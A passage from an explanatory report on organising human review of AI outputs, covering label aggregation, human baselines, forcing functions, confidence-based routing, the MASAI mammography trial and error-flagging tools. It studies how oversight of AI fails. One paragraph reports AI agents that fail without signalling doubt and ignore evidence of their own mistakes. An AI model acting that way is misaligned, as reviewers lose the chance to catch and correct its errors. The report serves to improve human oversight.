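
1. takes the majority vote as a provisional answer for each item;
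2. compares each person's labels with the provisional answers to estimate that person's two rates;
3. uses the rates to calculate the probability of each answer for every item, giving more weight to people who seem more accurate;
4. repeats the last two steps, using the new probabilities, until the results stop changing.

Suppose 20% of outputs contain an error. One labeller has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and two others have 60% and 30%. The good labeller flags an output and the other two pass it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it contains an error are

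(0.20/0.80) × (0.95/0.05) × (0.40/0.70) × (0.40/0.70) ≈ 1.55

This is a probability of 61%, so the method sides with the good labeller against the majority.

The method assumes that people's errors are independent once the right answer is known. But two labellers might share a mistaken rule that makes them both wrong on the same 100 of 1,000 items, and be right on the rest. A third labeller, without this rule, might be right on 95% of both groups. The first two always agree, so the method takes their answers as the truth and estimates that they are never wrong. The third agrees with them on 855 of the 900 ordinary items and 5 of the other 100, so she appears to be right 86% of the time. The method therefore ranks the best labeller last and accepts all 100 shared errors as correct.

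It also assumes each person's error rates are the same for every item, although hard cases tend to mislead everyone. The estimated rates will be unreliable if each person has labelled only a few items. Rare errors that most people miss, like the cancerous blood cells discussed earlier, cause the same problem as a shared rule. Items with independently established answers help with all these problems because they let the organisation measure people's errors instead of inferring them from agreement.

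The method also assumes a single right answer, so it can erase the legitimate disagreements discussed earlier. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites research that found the same problem with majority voting.

### Measuring a human baseline

A claim that a machine performs at human level depends on which humans the developer tested and how. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper were correct, on average, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. But when criticisms also had to be significant and well supported, GPT-5.2 outscored even the best human, with 60% compared with 48% for the best and 36% for the worst. The researchers also limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and may have included more minor points.

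*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. It also asks developers to report how well people did, under what conditions and with what resources, and how the human test differed from the model's, for example if the model had a search engine and the people had no reference books. Developers without a human baseline are asked to explain why and offer another point of comparison.

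The people who provide the human baseline should not be the ones who wrote the key, since they would agree with many of their own mistakes. A developer can then sample the questions on which the machine or the baseline group disagreed with the key and ask other experts to settle them without knowing who gave which answer. If the key is wrong in many of these cases, the machine and the people may both be better than their scores suggest, and the gap between them may change.

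## Which ways of organising human review have been shown to help?

Rest breaks and prompt feedback help people who monitor for long periods, and planted errors help reviewers who search in the wrong places. A formula that imitates how a reviewer scores cases removes some of her inconsistency. Organisations can also change how many people judge a case, what they have to record, when they see the machine's answer and which cases reach them. The evidence for these measures ranges from a trial with over 100,000 women to four people's ratings of one research paper.

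### Averaging independent judgments

Averaging several people's judgments reduces noise, but it helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Let σ² be the variance of one reviewer's errors and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two reviewers. The variance of the average of n judgments is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging the judgments of more reviewers reduces only the errors they don't share. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.3, the average of five reviewers has 0.3 + 0.7/5, or 44%, of the variance of a single judgment, and adding more reviewers can't bring it below 30%.

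| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 2 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 28% | 19% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 44% | 37% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 64% | 60% |

An organisation with five reviewers and a ρ of 0.3 could lower the variance from 44% to 37% by hiring five more. Lowering ρ to 0.1 instead would bring the variance down to 28%, still with five reviewers. The organisation might do that by choosing reviewers with different training and having them write down their verdicts before they talk to each other.

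Reviewers' errors overlap, so a majority vote helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked 475 online workers to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, judged against labels from more careful raters. A majority vote, with an average of 5.5 workers per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If errors had been independent and the sentences equally difficult, a majority vote of five workers would have been right about 90% of the time. Voting produced little more than a third of that potential gain, probably because some sentences misled most people.

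Giving reviewers the same AI-written critique may make their errors overlap more. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper from one such critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper can't prove much, but a manager who saw only the scores based on the critique might mistake their agreement for accuracy. Adding more AI reviewers may not restore the variety. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) notes that in the study by Kim and colleagues, AI reviews of research papers overlapped much more with one another than human reviews did.

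The main drawback of independent double review is the labour it requires. Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, although *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the programmes are short of radiologists and that each radiologist reads hundreds of images a week, nearly all of them normal.

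### Scoring the parts before the whole

A reviewer who gives only an overall verdict may let one feature, such as a neat layout, influence her judgment of everything else. In structured judgment, she scores each component separately, on a scale with examples, and gives an overall verdict only at the end.

The best evidence that structure improves human judgment comes from job interviews. Daniel Kahneman had army interviewers rate recruits on six traits, one at a time. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he reports that the sum of the six ratings predicted soldiers' performance much better than the interviewers' overall impressions had under the old system. An intuitive score that interviewers gave after rating the traits did about as well as the sum, so intuition was useful once they had considered each trait separately. In a 2022 review of research on hiring, Paul Sackett and colleagues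 estimated that ratings from structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones.

There is less evidence from people who check machines. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three social scientists used a shared guide to score 280 pieces of AI-assisted research, without knowing how much human supervision each had received. Their average agreement (kappa) was 0.67, which is high for expert judgments of open-ended work, but nobody scored the same research without the guide. A form also can't stop people from bringing in their own preferences. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), some people who examined screenshots for usability problems used the reporting form to request features that they wanted but users didn't need.

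Checklists address a simpler weakness, people's tendency to forget steps they know they should take. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item safety checklist, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. That study only compared results before and after the checklist was introduced. In a later trial, Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

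The same checklist made little difference in Ontario. David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before and after 101 hospitals adopted it. The death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. The hospitals reported that staff almost always used the checklist, but staff can tick a box without doing the check. Ontario's patients also had fewer complications to begin with, so there was less to prevent. An organisation that gives its reviewers a checklist should therefore measure how many errors they catch rather than how often they complete it.

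### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If a machine's wrong answers sway people, reviewers could decide before seeing its answer. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, an interruption that makes someone think before accepting a quick answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and having to consider another diagnosis before accepting the first.

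*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three versions on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

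| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing functions more than tripled correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than having to wait.

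Overall accuracy rose by only one point. If forcing added 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, people must have done about 5 points worse where it was right. That estimate is rough, and the drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, the same design would lower total accuracy with a machine that errs in 5% of cases. It would then be worthwhile only where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

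People found the forcing functions more complex than seeing the AI's suggestion immediately. The more someone trusted or liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so an organisation that chooses its reviewers' preferred interface may get the one that lets through the most errors. The designs also slow review: a 30-second wait adds two and a half hours to a queue of 300 cases, and reviewers who decide before seeing the suggestion do much of the work the machine was supposed to save.

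Forcing doesn't always work either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on those judgments. The measures did least for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most. Making reviewers pause also doesn't give them knowledge they lack. Sánchez reports that gaps in doctors' knowledge contribute about as much to wrong diagnoses as biased thinking does, and that training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent results.

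People who have formed their own view may also ignore good advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a modest sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They were no more likely to revise their own rating when the AI's was right (17%) than when it was wrong (21%).

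### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Reviewers have more time for each case if they see fewer of them. One way to choose cases for review is to have the machine attach a confidence score to each answer, then accept answers above a threshold and send the rest to people. Errors should also be more common among those cases, which makes the errors easier to catch.

Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and ran it 50 times on each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with that verdict. The AI alone was correct on 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers then replaced its answer with a majority vote of people on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. On these, the AI was correct 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%, so using the vote raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the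 62% threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best on these sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences.

This approach misses errors that the AI makes with high confidence. The AI made about 236 errors, but only about 111 of them were in the 280 sentences that people reviewed. Even if reviewers had corrected all of those, the other 125 or so would have remained, and accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%. Raising the confidence threshold so that people review more sentences doesn't solve this, because people were less accurate than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was higher. With a threshold of 74% or more, the combination was no better than the AI alone.

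Confidence of this kind measures reliability, not validity. A model that repeats the same misconception in all 50 runs gets a perfect score, like the examiner who gave 8 every time to an answer worth 6. Reviewers can detect this problem by also checking a random sample of the confident answers. In this case about 7.6% of those answers were wrong, so a sample of 100 would have contained seven or eight errors. Checking it would not have corrected the whole set, but it would have shown that high confidence did not mean near-certainty.

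Another AI model can instead choose which cases people review. *ACT as Human* (2025) had models look for mistakes in AI-written image labels so that people could recheck the suspicious ones. On three image sets, the best model for each task sent people 27% to 45% fewer labels that were already correct than random selection did, for the same number of human checks. The best model differed by task, so an organisation would first have to test several.

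AI agents can fail without signalling doubt. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to analyse the records of 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer who waited for an agent to ask for help would probably have missed many of these failures. An independent check for contrary evidence might have found them, but the researchers did not test one.

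### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI risk scores from 1 to 10 to select which mammograms a second radiologist would read. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI system also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists saw only after finishing their own reading. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

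Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that this was meant to make radiologists readier to suspect cancer where it was more likely and less ready where it was rare. In other words, the researchers used the score to adjust each radiologist's criterion (c) to the prevalence of cancer in that group of images.

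*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
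| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back for tests | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, screening found more cancers and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. A lower criterion alone would have raised both numbers, so sensitivity (d′) must have improved, from about 2.8 to 3.0. Radiologists also kept some independence. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously harmless, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them. If they had followed the AI every time, they would have recalled about 400 more women.

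The 12% drop in interval cancers is uncertain, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show only that the rate would not be more than 20% higher, and it narrowly did so.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screening rounds. Some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing tumours that the next screening would have found anyway, and a few might never have caused harm. Finding such cancers raises the share of cancers found by screening without preventing any illness. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

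The 44% reduction in workload counts readings, not hours, so it would overstate the time saved if each reading took longer with AI. The trial also covered only one AI system, one make of mammography machine and one round of screening, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). Because the trial tested the selection, the risk scores and the delayed marks together, it can't show which helped most.

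Studies in other countries had similar results but did not assign women at random. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and that slightly fewer women were recalled with AI. After Denmark's national programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell.

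Another arrangement hides the AI's result until the radiologists have finished their own readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study of this arrangement, called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each image. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had suspected anything. This did better than conventional reading. It keeps the first readings more independent of the AI than MASAI did, but it doesn't reduce the number of human readings.

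### AI tools that point to possible errors

Jain and colleagues also tested what an AI assistant should show people. Separate groups checked the doubtful sentences either alone or with one of nine kinds of help. Web search results with selected quotations were the only kind that raised accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The quotations helped people when the AI's own verdict, which this group did not see, was right, and did no harm when it was wrong.

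Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, the highest for any kind of help. But when the AI was wrong, people did significantly worse than they would have alone, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts made no difference, whether the AI was right or wrong. When there were enough people to take a majority vote, quotations raised accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 84.5% and the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%.

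The benefit did not last. In a later round with the same pool of workers, people without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Practice had apparently improved accuracy more than the tool had, although the less careful workers may also have dropped out. An organisation should therefore retest a tool once its reviewers have gained experience.

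A tool's warnings also take time to check, and some are false. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a 2025 test of AI models on 83 published papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had confirmed. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of a model's warnings matched one of them, although some of the other warnings may have pointed to real errors that nobody had confirmed.

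Newer systems seem to raise fewer false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran AI reviewers on papers without planted errors and had a panel judge their warnings. For most systems, under 10% of the warnings were clearly false. Warnings about mathematics, which a reviewer would need the most time to check, were false much more often. Among the leading systems, 30% of these were false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of warnings about general issues.

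The share of warnings that are false can mislead a buyer. On the machine-learning papers, more structured instructions cut GPT-5.5's false warnings from 12 to 9 and its total warnings from 131 to 69. The false share rose from 9% to 13%, even though reviewers had fewer false warnings to deal with.

An accurate tool can still do harm if reviewers stop checking what it leaves unmarked, as the British mammogram readers seemed to do when the system missed a cancer. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 60 of 100 errors. With a tool, she confirms 90% of the errors it flags but finds only 20% of the others, because she now reads the unflagged parts quickly. If the tool flags 70 errors, she finds 69 in total, more than she would alone. If it flags 40, she finds 48, and if it flags only 21, the rate of the best model in the 2025 test, she finds about 35. To know whether its tool helps, an organisation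 has to count how many errors its reviewers catch in the places the tool did not mark.
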